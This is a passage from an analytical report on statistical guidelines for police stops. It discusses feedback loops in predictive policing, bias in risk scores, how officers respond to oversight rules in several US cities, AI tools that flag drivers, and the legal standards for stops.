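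### Can deterrence justify a stop?

Goel and colleagues reply that, legally, deterrence cannot justify a stop without specific suspicion of the person. If a guideline shows that a kind of stop almost never finds a weapon, the department can't defend those stops by saying they frighten people who do carry weapons.

The legal reply limits which stops deterrence can justify, but deterrence can still be a reason for lawful ones. The judge in *Floyd v. City of New York* stressed that she was not ordering an end to stop and frisk, only requiring the police to carry it out lawfully. Lawful stops may discourage people from carrying weapons, so a department choosing a threshold for these stops can reasonably ask how much deterrence it would lose with a higher one. The legal reply can't be used to estimate how much crime a stricter guideline would allow.

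### Is the cost of fairness overstated?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, challenge the common claim that making a risk score fairer makes it less accurate and so puts the public at risk. They dispute, among others, the argument by Corbett-Davies and colleagues for a single threshold. They reanalyse the data on COMPAS, the risk score for defendants, and find that common statistical models made the racial bias in those data worse.

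Their main objection is that people measure accuracy with the COMPAS data, which record who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people in each of two groups reoffend, but police arrest 100 of them in one group and only 50 in the other. A model fitted to arrests will give the first group twice the risk of the second. Making the scores equal would then appear to reduce accuracy, because the model would predict arrests less well, even though it would predict crimes better.

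This is a good reason to distrust some estimates of what is lost, but it also makes the opposite claim hard to prove. Without a reliable record of who reoffended, nobody can directly check how much more or less accurately a fairer score predicts real crime.

The objection is also weaker for a guideline fitted to weapons found, which depend much less on police discretion than arrests do.

The Texas study gives stronger support for the idea that fairness can come with little loss, because it found no loss even when it counted success by what troopers found. But that result depends on how poorly the troopers could tell drivers apart. When a guideline sorts people well and more members of one group are above the threshold, equal search rates lead to a greater loss. A department might still accept that loss to spare unarmed people a search, but it should not expect the Texas result to hold.

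## Could a guideline entrench disparities over time?

A police department would probably use a stop guideline for years and refit it as officers filed new stop forms. The guideline would have influenced which stops officers made, so the department would be refitting it to data that the guideline had partly shaped. Many critics of police software fear that this feedback loop widens disparities. Most of the evidence for this concerns predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen.

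### How a patrol forecast can seem to prove itself right

If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, they record more of the crime there. Software that forecasts crime from those records then rates the neighbourhood as high in crime, and commanders send more officers. Those officers find more crime, which makes the forecast look correct.

Suppose areas A and B have the same amount of crime, and in either area one patrol in ten finds an offence. Police used to patrol A more, so the records start with 60 offences in A and 40 in B. Each year the department sends 800 of its 1,000 patrols to the area with more recorded crime.

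| | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Offences found in A | Offences found in B | A's share of all recorded crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | – | – | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Year 1 | 800 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 70% |
| Year 2 | 800 | 200 | 80 | 20 | 73% |

After two years, A seems to have nearly three times as much crime as B.

*To predict and serve* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) looked for this effect in Oakland, California. Police there made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two mostly non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. But a national health survey, combined with a model of the city's population, suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly. Lum and Isaac ran the police records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a large seller of forecasting software. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents for extra policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although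 the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

So far this only repeats a bias already in the records. To test for a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would discover 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those discoveries to the data for later forecasts. The gap between the forecasts for the targeted places and those for everywhere else then kept growing.

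In Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol replied that it does not forecast drug crime, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answers in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that neighbourhoods also differ in how much crime residents report. She adds that the loop would distort the records even if they were accurate at first.

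*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models predictive policing with an urn of coloured balls. Each day an officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols area A if it was red or area B if it was black. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of that colour to the urn. If patrols find crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, the officer ends up going only to B. If the two rates are equal, the long-run split of patrols depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start.

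Crimes that residents report reduce the problem, because reports come in wherever the officer goes. But they don't remove it. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, then:

A's share of patrols = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − κλ )

Here λ is A's true share of crime, and κ is the sum of the two areas' crime rates divided by their difference. If the rates are 10% in A and 20% in B, λ is 1/3 and κ is 3. A should get 33% of the patrols but gets only 27%.

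### What later tests found

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports evidence from real patrols in three Los Angeles police divisions. Officers received a daily map of 20 small target areas, picked by an algorithm on randomly chosen days and by a human analyst on the others. The racial make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analyst's, but the algorithm's areas also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower there.

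This is reassuring about that system, which used only reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars. It is weaker evidence about feedback loops, because the two kinds of day alternated in the same divisions. If patrols were slowly distorting the records, both maps would have been affected. The analysts' maps may also have been biased already. R Street's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* reports that several researchers who wrote a 2015 study of PredPol's field trials, including the Los Angeles trials, had a financial stake in the company.

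*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore to compare predictive policing with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers to places with a lot of recorded crime. Both produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate at first, but its bias grew faster. In some versions the loop sent more officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the pattern in Oakland.

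Semsar and colleagues also describe a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, who based forecasts only on crimes that victims had reported. The forecasts included too few hot spots in districts where victims report less, so using victims' reports may introduce a new bias even though it avoids another.

Feedback seems to be a real danger for patrol forecasts, though its size and direction depend on the city and its records. Going back to older methods would not necessarily avoid it.

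### Why hit rates behave differently

Patrol forecasts use the number of recorded crimes, while the New York guideline uses the hit rate, which falls when officers make many extra stops on weak evidence.

Suppose officers in area A stop people on weak grounds more readily than officers in area B. In each area, officers make 100 stops a year on strong grounds and find a weapon in 20% of them. On weak grounds, they make 900 stops in A and find a weapon in 1% of them, and make 100 stops in B and find a weapon in 4%. The department then adopts a guideline that applies a 3% threshold separately to each kind of stop in each area.

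| | Stops in A | Weapons found in A | Stops in B | Weapons found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past records | 1,000 | 29 | 200 | 24 |
| Year 1 | 100 | 20 | 200 | 24 |
| Year 2 | 100 | 20 | 200 | 24 |

In the patrol example, heavy policing of A in the past led to more policing later, but here it leads to fewer stops because officers found so little in the extra ones. The second year brings no further change, as long as nobody refits the guideline.

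The guideline also doesn't determine where officers patrol, since it only prevents stops they were about to make. The original loop could return if commanders assigned patrols based on the number of weapons found. Even then, the guideline would weaken the loop in this example, because it reduces the number of weapons found in A from 29 to 20, fewer than in B.

So the basic feedback argument doesn't apply to the New York rule. A disparity can still persist if it comes from stops above the threshold, but the rule by itself would not make it grow.

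### When biased officers produce a biased rule

Rambachan and Roth (2019) reach a similar conclusion about race in *Bias In, Bias Out*. They show that bias in officers' choices can make a model either harsher or more lenient towards the group that officers treat worse, depending on what the model predicts.

Suppose 100 Black men and 100 white men would look identical on the form. In each group, 20 behave in a way that indicates a 30% chance of having a weapon, and the other 80 have a 5% chance. Officers can see the behaviour, but the form doesn't record it. Unbiased officers would search only the 20 in each group, and the hit rate would be 30% for both.

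Now suppose officers search all 100 Black men but still only 20 white men. They find ten weapons on the Black men, a hit rate of 10%, and six on the white men, a hit rate of 30%. A model that uses race will rate the Black men as less risky. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal".

The result changes if the model predicts whom officers will search, because officers searched every Black man but only a fifth of the white men. It also changes if the model treats everyone officers didn't search as unarmed, because the records then show weapons on 10% of all the Black men and 6% of all the white men, so the Black men look riskier. Patrol forecasts have a similar flaw, since a place where no officer looked can appear crime-free in the records.

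Rambachan and Roth checked this on New York records from 2008 to 2013, which include over 350,000 searches. They hid the officers' stated reasons from the model and simulated different amounts of bias by leaving out some searches. As the simulated bias against Black people grew, fewer of them appeared in the half with the highest predicted risk. More of them appeared there as the bias grew if the model instead predicted the search itself, or assumed that people who weren't searched were unarmed.

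The New York guideline predicts weapons among people whom officers stopped, which is the favourable case for bias reversal. But bias reversal assumes that officers honestly record what they find. It would fail if they planted evidence on Black people or ignored weapons on white people. It also requires a model that includes race or facts that reveal a person's race. Without them, the effect can be in either direction, so the short score, which omits race, might not benefit.

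### Refitting on filtered stops

After a year under the guideline in the earlier example, the new forms from A would contain no weak stops. Anyone refitting the model on those forms would have to use data from other places to estimate the hit rate of weak stops in A. If the estimate were the 4% seen in B, the guideline would allow all 900 weak stops again. The department could also make the opposite mistake, because it would not discover if weak stops in A would now find a weapon 10% of the time.

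The full New York model could go wrong even without a refit, because one of its inputs is the local hit rate over the previous year. That rate would rise from 2.9% to 20% in A just because officers had dropped the weak stops. The model could then give higher estimates to new stops there, although nobody in A had become more likely to carry a weapon.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that refitting a model only on accepted cases can push it as far from the right answer as its settings allow, even if people's behaviour never changes. In the paper's example, everyone would succeed, but the model accepts only one kind of person. Each refit uses only the successes of the people accepted, so it never corrects the model's predictions for those it rejects.

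### Gaming, permission and displacement

Officers could tick "suspicious object" to get a stop past the threshold, since that item alone is worth three points. Suppose they make 100 genuine stops for suspicious objects and find 20 weapons, then tick the same box for 400 weak stops and find four. The recorded hit rate for suspicious objects falls from 20% to about 5%. Until someone notices, every stop complies with the guideline on paper, and the guideline protects none of the 400 people stopped on weak grounds. A refit would reduce the points for suspicious objects, but it could then rule out the genuine stops too. Goel and colleagues similarly warn that defendants may learn to game risk scores.

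A department might also start treating a passing score as permission to stop someone. The guideline applies only to stops the officer would have made anyway, but supervisors could easily forget that condition once the score was in daily use. This would be especially harmful in an area with a threshold of zero, where every stop passes and an officer could cite the score to defend a stop based on a hunch.

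Even if officers follow the guideline perfectly, it could make unequal patrols harder to challenge. If commanders send far more officers to A than to B, the department can say that every extra stop in A passed a statistical test. Lum and Isaac make this complaint about patrol software, which they say lends "unwarranted legitimacy" to biased policing. The complaint seems at least as strong against a stop guideline, which takes the patrols as given.

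Officers could also turn to tactics that the guideline doesn't cover. Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick and colleagues found in *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing* that legal settlements in Chicago and Philadelphia reduced pedestrian stops, but that traffic stops rose at the same time, which kept the overall racial disparities in place. A New York guideline for weapon stops would leave officers free to stop people on suspicion of other crimes.

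### Harcourt's argument against profiling

Bernard Harcourt argued in *Against Prediction* (2007) that profiling can increase crime even when the profile is accurate. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises how this applies to predictive policing: police suppress crime where they concentrate, but crime may rise where they watch less.

Suppose police move 100 stops from group B to group A because members of A offend more often. If the extra stops prevent five crimes in A and the missing stops allow eight more in B, total crime rises by three. Crime rises whenever moving a stop prevents fewer crimes in the profiled group than it allows in the other. It would not rise if A responded to the change at least as strongly as B, and the groups' offending rates alone can't determine which group responds more strongly.

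Harcourt also argued that profiling distorts who has a criminal record. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people in A are offenders, and 100 of 1,000 in B. Members of A are then 60% of all offenders. If police search 300 people in A and 100 in B at random, they catch about 45 offenders in A and ten in B, so members of A make up 82% of those caught. Employers and courts would see a much larger difference between the groups than really exists, and later risk scores would contain the same error.

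Testing Harcourt's condition requires knowing how strongly each group responds to policing. The New York evidence is only indirect, because Tebes and Fagan compared neighbourhoods rather than racial groups. They found no measurable rise in overall crime when the NYPD cut its stops. If stops deter few crimes in any group, shifting them from one group to another will not change total crime much.

The argument about crime is a weak objection to the New York guideline because the guideline doesn't move stops from one group to another. In the replay, stops fell sharply for Black people and for everyone else. Total crime could still rise if the stops that were cut had been deterring it, but not because police had shifted their attention to the profiled group. The argument about records applies more to the patrols and past stops that the guideline leaves in place.

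### Does heavier policing make scores less accurate?

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) shows how unequal policing can make scores that courts use before trial less precise for the group that police watch more. These scores add up items such as earlier arrests and convictions. Heavily policed people collect more of these items even if they will never commit a violent crime, so the scores wrongly flag more of them.

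The share of flagged people who go on to offend is:

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π) / π) / LR)

π is the share of the whole group who will offend. LR, the likelihood ratio, is the share of offenders whom the score flags divided by the share of non-offenders whom it flags.

In Pollanen's example, 3% of each group will offend violently, and the score flags 62.4% of those people in both groups. Among people who will not offend, each of the ten possible risk items applies to 15% of the less policed group and 35% of the more policed group.

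| | Less policed group | More policed group |
|---|---|---|
| Non-offenders wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| Precision | 64% | 11% |

Changing the threshold does not restore the lost information. But the size of the gap in precision depends on the model's assumptions. If offenders in the more policed group also collect more risk items, the gap shrinks from about sixfold to fivefold. The model describes a single moment, so it doesn't show whether the gap grows over time.

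The New York score doesn't use criminal records, so these figures don't apply to it. But it could lose precision for Black people in a similar way if officers ticked "suspicious object" more readily for them than for white people.

### Possible safeguards

For patrol forecasts, Ensign and colleagues suggest discarding a larger share of the crimes discovered in the places that officers visit most. If 900 of 1,000 patrols go to A and 100 to B, and a tenth of patrols in each area find a crime, the records will contain 90 crimes in A and ten in B. Keeping 10% of A's crimes and 90% of B's leaves nine in each, matching the areas' equal crime rates. In simulations with the Oakland data, this method brought patrols close to the true crime rates. The simulations assumed that officers on patrol discover crime at its true rate, which may not hold on real streets.

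Valdrighi and colleagues propose refitting the model by keeping the details of rejected cases, setting a range for how they might have turned out, and fitting to a cautious estimate within that range. In a lending simulation, this worked almost as well as knowing every outcome. Banks keep the applications they reject, but officers don't fill in a form when they decide against a stop, so a police department would have to ask them to log those decisions.

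It could instead keep the old, unfiltered forms in the data, but they would become less relevant each year. Or it could exempt a small random sample of otherwise lawful stops from the guideline. This would give it up-to-date records of low-scoring stops, but officers would knowingly make some stops in which they were unlikely to find anything.

To catch false ticks, auditors could regularly run the body-camera check suggested earlier for hindsight. The court-appointed monitor's team already audits New York stops for lawfulness, so this would extend its current work. To keep officers from treating the score as permission to stop someone, the department could adopt a rule that they may never give a score as a reason for a stop. How well either measure would work depends partly on how officers respond to rules.

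Outsiders would also need figures the guideline doesn't produce. Semsar and colleagues recommend simulating predictive policing with a city's own data to help authorities and residents judge whether it is fair. Pollanen recommends giving courts separate results for each group and a plain statement of how often a "high-risk" label is right, but does not test how judges would react. A police department could similarly publish stops per resident alongside hit rates. Including traffic stops and stops for other suspected crimes would show whether those rose as weapon stops fell.

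## Do officers change their stops when given rules?

No police force is publicly known to have used a stop guideline or run a trial of one. Goel and Perelman wrote in *Combatting Police Discrimination* that police would need to become more receptive to algorithms that could help them reduce bias. A force could be testing a score without saying so. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) note in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* that British police forces do not have to publish records of the algorithms they use, and that only two such records had appeared as of 2025.

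Nobody has measured whether officers would follow a stop score, ignore it or work around it. The nearest evidence comes from cities where officers came under closer supervision or new legal limits.

### A memo in New York

On 4 March 2013, the plaintiffs in the Floyd case asked the court to make NYPD officers justify each stop in writing. The next day, the department's chief of patrol ordered nearly the same thing. Officers already had to describe their stops in their notebooks, but they did not have to show the notes to anyone. The order required them to give photocopies to a supervisor after every shift.

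*Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (Mummolo 2018) uses this order to test whether supervision changes whom officers stop. The order was sudden, which helps the test because officers who had known about it for months might have changed their habits gradually. The plaintiffs' lawyer thought the memo was a hurried response to the court filing, but the chief testified that the timing was a coincidence.

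Mummolo analysed about 830,000 weapon stops from 2008 to 2015, using models of this form:

chance of finding a weapon = α + τ × memo + time trend

Here α is a constant, and *memo* is 0 for stops before 5 March 2013 and 1 for stops from that day on. The time trend allows for gradual changes, so τ measures only the sudden jump. If the hit rate had risen gradually to 3.5% by 4 March and was 5.5% the next day, τ would be about two percentage points.

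The hit rate was about 3.5% before the memo, and estimates of the jump range from one to five percentage points. The five-point estimate is the difference between the average before the memo and the average after it, so it includes the effects of everything else that happened up to 2015, such as the Floyd ruling and a change of mayor. Estimates from models that allow for trends are between one and three points, which is a more believable effect for the memo itself.

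The hit rate rose because officers made fewer stops, while the number of stops that found a weapon did not measurably change. Officers had been making about 276 weapon stops a day in the last four months of 2012. Mummolo's eight estimates of the immediate fall range from 31 to 121 weapon stops a day, and five are statistically significant. If officers cut their stops from 276 a day to 196 and still found ten weapons a day, for example, their hit rate would rise from 3.6% to 5.1%.

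Weapon stops had already fallen sharply during 2012, but the hit rate had barely changed. This complicates the earlier comparison with late 2013. Officers were then making far fewer stops and succeeding much more often, but the memo was also in force. Telling officers to make fewer stops may not be enough to improve their choices. Mummolo thinks they also needed to believe that someone would read their reasons.

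He interviewed six officers about the memo in early 2015. "They're really watching us now," one recalled thinking. Some said officers had begun to avoid stops unless they saw something highly incriminating. They still had a motive to make promising stops, because taking a gun off the street brings prestige. Six officers are too few to represent a department of more than 30,000, but their account fits the finding that stops fell while the number of weapons found did not.

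### Did officers change their stops or their paperwork?

Officers could have raised the recorded hit rate without changing what they did on the street. Suppose an officer stops someone on suspicion of carrying a weapon, finds nothing, and writes "burglary" on the form as the suspected crime. The failed stop then disappears from the weapon statistics.

Mummolo found no sign that officers were relabelling failed weapon stops as stops for other crimes. If they had been, the number of stops for other crimes should have risen, but it fell. The share of those stops that found a weapon, normally 0.4%, should also have dropped, but it stayed about the same.

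Officers may also have stopped reporting some of the stops that found nothing, and this is harder to rule out. Mummolo argues that hiding a stop would be riskier for an officer than reporting an unsuccessful one. He also found a similar jump among uniformed officers, whom people can identify more easily if they complain. But the body-camera study found many unreported stops in 2022, so the risk evidently does not deter every officer. Unreported stops could therefore explain some of the rise in 2013, but only if they became more common almost overnight.

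The Floyd trial was also under way by 18 March, and its publicity may have made officers more cautious. Mummolo repeated the analysis using only stops close to the date of the memo. Most estimates were again between one and five points, but they were less precise because they used fewer stops.

The memo's longer-term effects are less clear. Officers found fewer weapons in the following months and years, but Mummolo cannot tell whether the memo contributed. He found no jump in homicides.

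He also found no evidence that the memo closed the racial gap in hit rates. Across the full period, the hit rate seemed to improve more for white suspects and in neighbourhoods with more white residents, but the estimates close to the date of the memo were too imprecise to confirm this. Officers may have become more careful with everyone while still requiring less evidence to stop Black people.

The memo required officers to explain their stops but didn't help them decide which ones to drop. A guideline would provide that help, and a department could combine the two by having officers record the score along with their reasons. Supervisors would have to read these notes critically. In the recent New York audits, supervisors approved nearly all the stops that independent reviewers judged unlawful, so officers might stop worrying about scrutiny once they learned how lenient it was.

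### Officers under investigation in Seattle

In Seattle, officers changed their behaviour before anyone had given them new rules. The federal government announced in March 2011 that it was investigating the city's police for excessive force and racial bias. Community groups had asked for an investigation after several incidents, including an officer's fatal shooting of John T. Williams, a Native American woodcarver. The investigators reviewed records and policies. The city did not agree to a programme of reforms until July 2012.

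Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, compared changes across Seattle's neighbourhoods and with other cities. During the investigation, officers made 24% fewer stops on their own initiative. Traffic stops and stops for suspicious activity, which officers have a good deal of choice about making, had been 55% of the total but accounted for more than 90% of the fall.

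Campbell found no detectable effect on serious crime, and the estimates rule out a rise of more than 2–3%. The results were similar for fatal car crashes and 911 calls. These additional measures are useful because residents who distrust the police may report fewer crimes, which would make official figures understate crime.

It is less clear that Seattle's officers dropped the right stops. The share of stops that ended in an arrest fell, whereas New York's hit rate for weapons rose. Seattle's officers may have given up some productive stops or become more reluctant to arrest people. In minority neighbourhoods, stops fell more than elsewhere and the arrest rate fell less, so Campbell thinks the stops officers dropped there may have been less productive.

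After the investigation ended, officers began making more stops again, although stops in minority neighbourhoods stayed below their earlier level. A department that introduced a guideline during a court case or scandal might see a similar rebound when outsiders stopped paying attention, so it would need to measure the guideline's effect over several years.

Officers' arrest reports also became 42 words longer, an increase of 26%. Longer reports could make officers' decisions easier to check, but officers may have added words mainly to protect themselves. The research on "scripts" in New York showed that even a full explanation can be a standard one.

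Seattle may be a favourable case. Campbell writes that earlier studies mostly found that crime rises when oversight leads police to do less. Some of them looked at investigations that followed widely publicised police violence, when public anger may have changed how both officers and residents behaved. Seattle's investigation caused relatively little outrage.

### Nashville changed its mind

Officers may follow a rule their commanders resent, but a rule will probably last longer if commanders believe in it. Nashville's police had a policy of pulling drivers over for minor violations, such as a broken taillight. In 2012 they made up to ten times as many traffic stops per resident as police in similar cities. They said the stops prevented serious crimes such as burglary by catching people on their way to or from the scene.

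Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested this with the department's records by comparing weeks within the same small area of the city in 2017. If the stops prevented crime, weeks with more stops than usual should have had less crime than usual, but the researchers found no such pattern.

One possible explanation is that commanders sent officers wherever they expected trouble. Suppose an area would have had 12 crimes in a week instead of its usual 10, but extra stops prevented two of them. The records would show more stops and the usual 10 crimes, as if the stops had done nothing. Commanders planned each week's stops partly from the previous week's crime, so the researchers adjusted for the previous week's crime and stops, as well as the area and month. A large increase in stops (one standard deviation) was still associated with about 2.5% more crime.

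In 2017 Nashville's police stopped Black drivers 68% more often than white drivers for violations such as broken lights and expired plates. After adjusting for heavier enforcement in high-crime neighbourhoods, the gap was 37%.

In 2018, after these findings and years of campaigning by community groups, the department cut back on traffic stops. By 2019 it was making about 56,000 a year, nearly 80% fewer than in 2017, and crime had not risen. Nobody can say how much of the change was due to the statistics rather than the campaign. But the case suggests that a department may drop many of its stops once it sees little benefit from them in its own data.

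The same article makes a similar case about New York. In 2011 officers found a weapon in about 7,300 stops but a gun in only about 800. They made almost 900 stops for each gun found. A new version of the replay, not limited to weapon stops, gave much the same result.

### When officers turn to a different kind of stop

A rule can achieve its stated aim even if police go on stopping people as often as before. The Chicago police department's settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) over pedestrian stops took effect at the start of 2016. The department reported about 600,000 pedestrian stops in 2015 and about 100,000 in 2016. The actual fall was larger, because the 2015 figure left out stops that led to an arrest or other enforcement.

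Meanwhile, traffic stops rose from about 100,000 in 2015 to nearly 600,000 in 2019. In 2014 Chicago officers mostly stopped drivers for how they were driving, but by 2019 most stops were for faulty equipment, licence plates or registration, which give officers many more cars to choose from. Relative to their share of the adult population, Black drivers were more than five times as likely as white drivers to be stopped that year. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found that each racial group's combined rate of pedestrian and traffic stops had roughly returned to its level before the settlement.

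In Philadelphia, which had reached a settlement in 2011, pedestrian stops fell from more than 200,000 in 2014 to fewer than 100,000 in both 2018 and 2019. Traffic stops almost doubled over the same period. Combined stops per person hardly changed for any racial group.

In both cities, officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers more often than white drivers and found contraband less often.

| Drivers stopped, 2014–2019 | Chicago: searched | Chicago: searches that found contraband | Philadelphia: searched | Philadelphia: searches that found contraband |
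|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.6% | 27% | 3.3% | 34% |
| Black | 1.5% | 17% | 5.5% | 24% |
| Hispanic | 2.5% | 20% | 5.8% | 23% |

Under Gaebler and Goel's combined test, this pattern is a sign of a double standard. The settlements may therefore have moved the problem from pedestrian stops to vehicle stops.

The timing doesn't prove that officers replaced one kind of stop with another. The departments might have increased traffic enforcement anyway, and Chohlas-Wood and colleagues say the shift may not have been intentional. The new stops may also have been less intrusive on average, since few led to a search. But if a Black resident is stopped in his car instead of on foot, he has gained much less than the fall in pedestrian stops suggests.

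New York's memo does not seem to have led officers to replace weapon stops with other pedestrian stops, because stops for other suspected crimes also fell. Mummolo's data did not cover traffic stops. A guideline that applied only to weapon stops would leave more room for substitution than the memo, which covered every suspected crime.

### A score in the hands of a judge or an officer

American judges already receive risk scores such as COMPAS, but they work under different conditions from police officers. Someone else has usually calculated the score, and the judge can read the defendant's file and listen to lawyers before deciding. The decision is also recorded, so researchers can count how often judges disagree with the score and for which defendants.

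Officers would have to add up the points themselves, in seconds, and would also decide whether an object counts as suspicious. They could therefore get around the guideline without openly overruling it, and a researcher would see only a stop that met the guideline.

In another respect, following a guideline is easier for an officer than for a judge. A judge has to decide every case and can be blamed later for releasing someone with a high risk score. When an officer follows the guideline and doesn't stop someone, usually nobody will know that he considered it. Officers might readily accept such a rule if commanders did not judge them by the number of stops they made. During the 2000s, many New York officers said that they could be punished for reporting too few stops. A guideline would have forced them to choose between breaking it and risking punishment.

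### What would officers and residents accept?

Jorgensen and colleagues asked 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and four academics in Britain which police uses of AI they would accept. Over one day, the participants discussed 13 uses in small mixed groups and rated each as low, medium or unacceptable risk, paying particular attention to racial bias.

None of the 13 uses scored individual stops. The closest was a tool that estimates a person's risk of reoffending, and it was the only use that every group rejected, with all four groups that rated it calling it unacceptable. Participants objected to the idea itself and doubted that better design would fix it. One worksheet read, "bias issues are still baked into this". They also asked how a prediction would prevent reoffending, and some suggested asking instead what would help the person, such as housing or work.

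They were more open to mapping crime hot spots, which they rated as medium risk. They liked planning where to send people, but they objected to using arrest data and to treating more arrests as the goal. For serious crimes and under strict conditions, they also accepted live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition because a study had found that it performed differently for Black people.

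It is hard to guess how these participants would have rated a stop guideline. Like the reoffending tool, it uses police records to assign a number to a person. But it estimates whether someone has a weapon now, and it can only lead an officer to call off a stop. Participants generally preferred tools that informed an officer's decision to ones that might replace it. They also kept asking whether a tool worked and who would benefit. A trial that showed fewer fruitless stops of Black people would answer those questions better than an explanation of the model.

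We can't infer the British public's views from the workshop. The organisers recruited mainly through the networks of a police programme on race, so most participants already had an interest in the subject. The officers who took part worked on racial disparities or new technology, and patrol officers who would have to use a score might see it differently.

Participants also gave fairly good ratings to software that reviews body-camera footage for misconduct. They thought it could improve trust, especially if it also picked out good behaviour, but noted that officers sometimes leave their cameras off. Such software might help a department check whether officers apply a guideline honestly, though it couldn't review stops that weren't recorded.

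### AI tools that suggest whom to stop

American agencies already use software to prompt stops, though no force is known to use a score to limit them. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, Tau and Burke (2025) describe how the US Border Patrol records number plates with roadside cameras and uses an algorithm to flag vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Federal agents may pass a tip to local police, who look for a traffic violation that would justify pulling the driver over.

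In February 2025 an officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a delivery driver, for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. Border Patrol had requested the stop. Officers searched the truck and found no contraband, but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers who usually paid in cash, and prosecutors never charged him.

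Commercial software can now do similar work. In *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*, Stanley (2026) writes for the ACLU that Flock, which sells number-plate cameras, has advertised tools for finding suspicious travel patterns since 2025. He describes how an officer pulled over Grace Knowles on a road trip in September 2025. The officer first said she had stayed in the left lane too long, then later told her that a scan of her plate had shown suspicious travel. Greenwood (2026) notes in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law* that plate readers also have less contentious uses, such as finding stolen cars.

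*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes federal teams that use patterns in people's finances to choose whom to stop and search. It also discusses an app that immigration officers use to scan faces in the street. According to Bennie Thompson, a member of Congress, officials said that an officer may trust a match over a birth certificate. Laperruque and Stanley both oppose these practices, but several of the cases they cite come from court records and news investigations.

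Unlike the New York guideline, a flagging tool picks out people no officer had noticed, from among a very large number of innocent people. Suppose that 100 of a million cars on a highway are carrying drugs. Even a tool that flags 90 of those cars and only 1% of the others would flag about 10,000 innocent drivers, so fewer than 1% of the flagged cars would have drugs in them.

Nobody outside the agencies can calculate how often the programme finds contraband. One former Border Patrol agent told Tau and Burke that it did so 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another area knew of no successful case based only on travel patterns. By contrast, researchers could use New York's stop forms to count how often officers found what they were looking for.

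In 2022, Border Patrol noticed that Alek Schott, a Houston man, had made an overnight trip to a town near the Mexican border, and asked Bexar County deputies to stop him. The deputy who stopped him accused him of drifting out of his lane, which the dashboard video did not show. Deputies searched his car and found nothing. "Nine times out of 10, this is what happens," the deputy who had stopped him said afterwards. In September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable. According to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026), the verdict centred on evidence that the violation had not happened and that the stop followed from a county policy or custom.

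Hidden tips like these would also undermine the kind of supervision that seems to have worked in New York. A supervisor who reads only that a driver drifted out of his lane can't question the algorithm that flagged the driver. Anyone who later fitted a guideline to such records would learn how often officers find drugs on people who drift out of their lanes, even though the real reason for the stop was a trip to the border.

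## Can a statistical score lawfully justify a stop?

A stop score has three possible legal uses. A police department could give it to officers as a guide before they stop anyone. A judge could use it afterwards to decide whether a particular stop was lawful. Lawyers could use the estimates for thousands of stops to argue that a department discriminates. American courts would probably have little objection to the guide, but they have resisted judging single stops by percentages and have rarely accepted statistics alone as proof of discrimination.

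### Guiding officers before a stop

The Constitution sets a minimum of evidence for a stop, and a police department may require more. The New York guideline only rules out stops that officers would otherwise make, and a person who is not stopped has no Fourth Amendment complaint.

The guideline wouldn't change the legal minimum for a stop. An officer who stopped a man with a score of 1 where the department required 3 would break the department's rule, but the stop could still be lawful if the officer could state good reasons for it.

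A department could also use the estimates without asking officers to add up points. Goel and colleagues suggest that managers could tell officers to make fewer stops of an unproductive kind, such as those for "furtive movements" in Brownsville, a neighbourhood in Brooklyn.

Using race in the score would be much harder to defend. When a government rule classifies people by race, courts apply "strict scrutiny", which requires the government to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In the *Floyd liability opinion* (2013), Judge Shira Scheindlin applied this test to the NYPD's practice of directing officers to target young Black men and found that the practice failed. Strict scrutiny applies whether a racial classification helps or harms people, so the city couldn't avoid it by pointing out that the full New York model tends to lower its estimates for Black people.

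The short score avoids this problem by leaving race out. Its area thresholds affect racial groups differently, but a challenger would have to prove that the department chose the thresholds for that reason. Officers may still use race to look for a particular suspect, for example if a victim describes a robber as a white man in a red coat.

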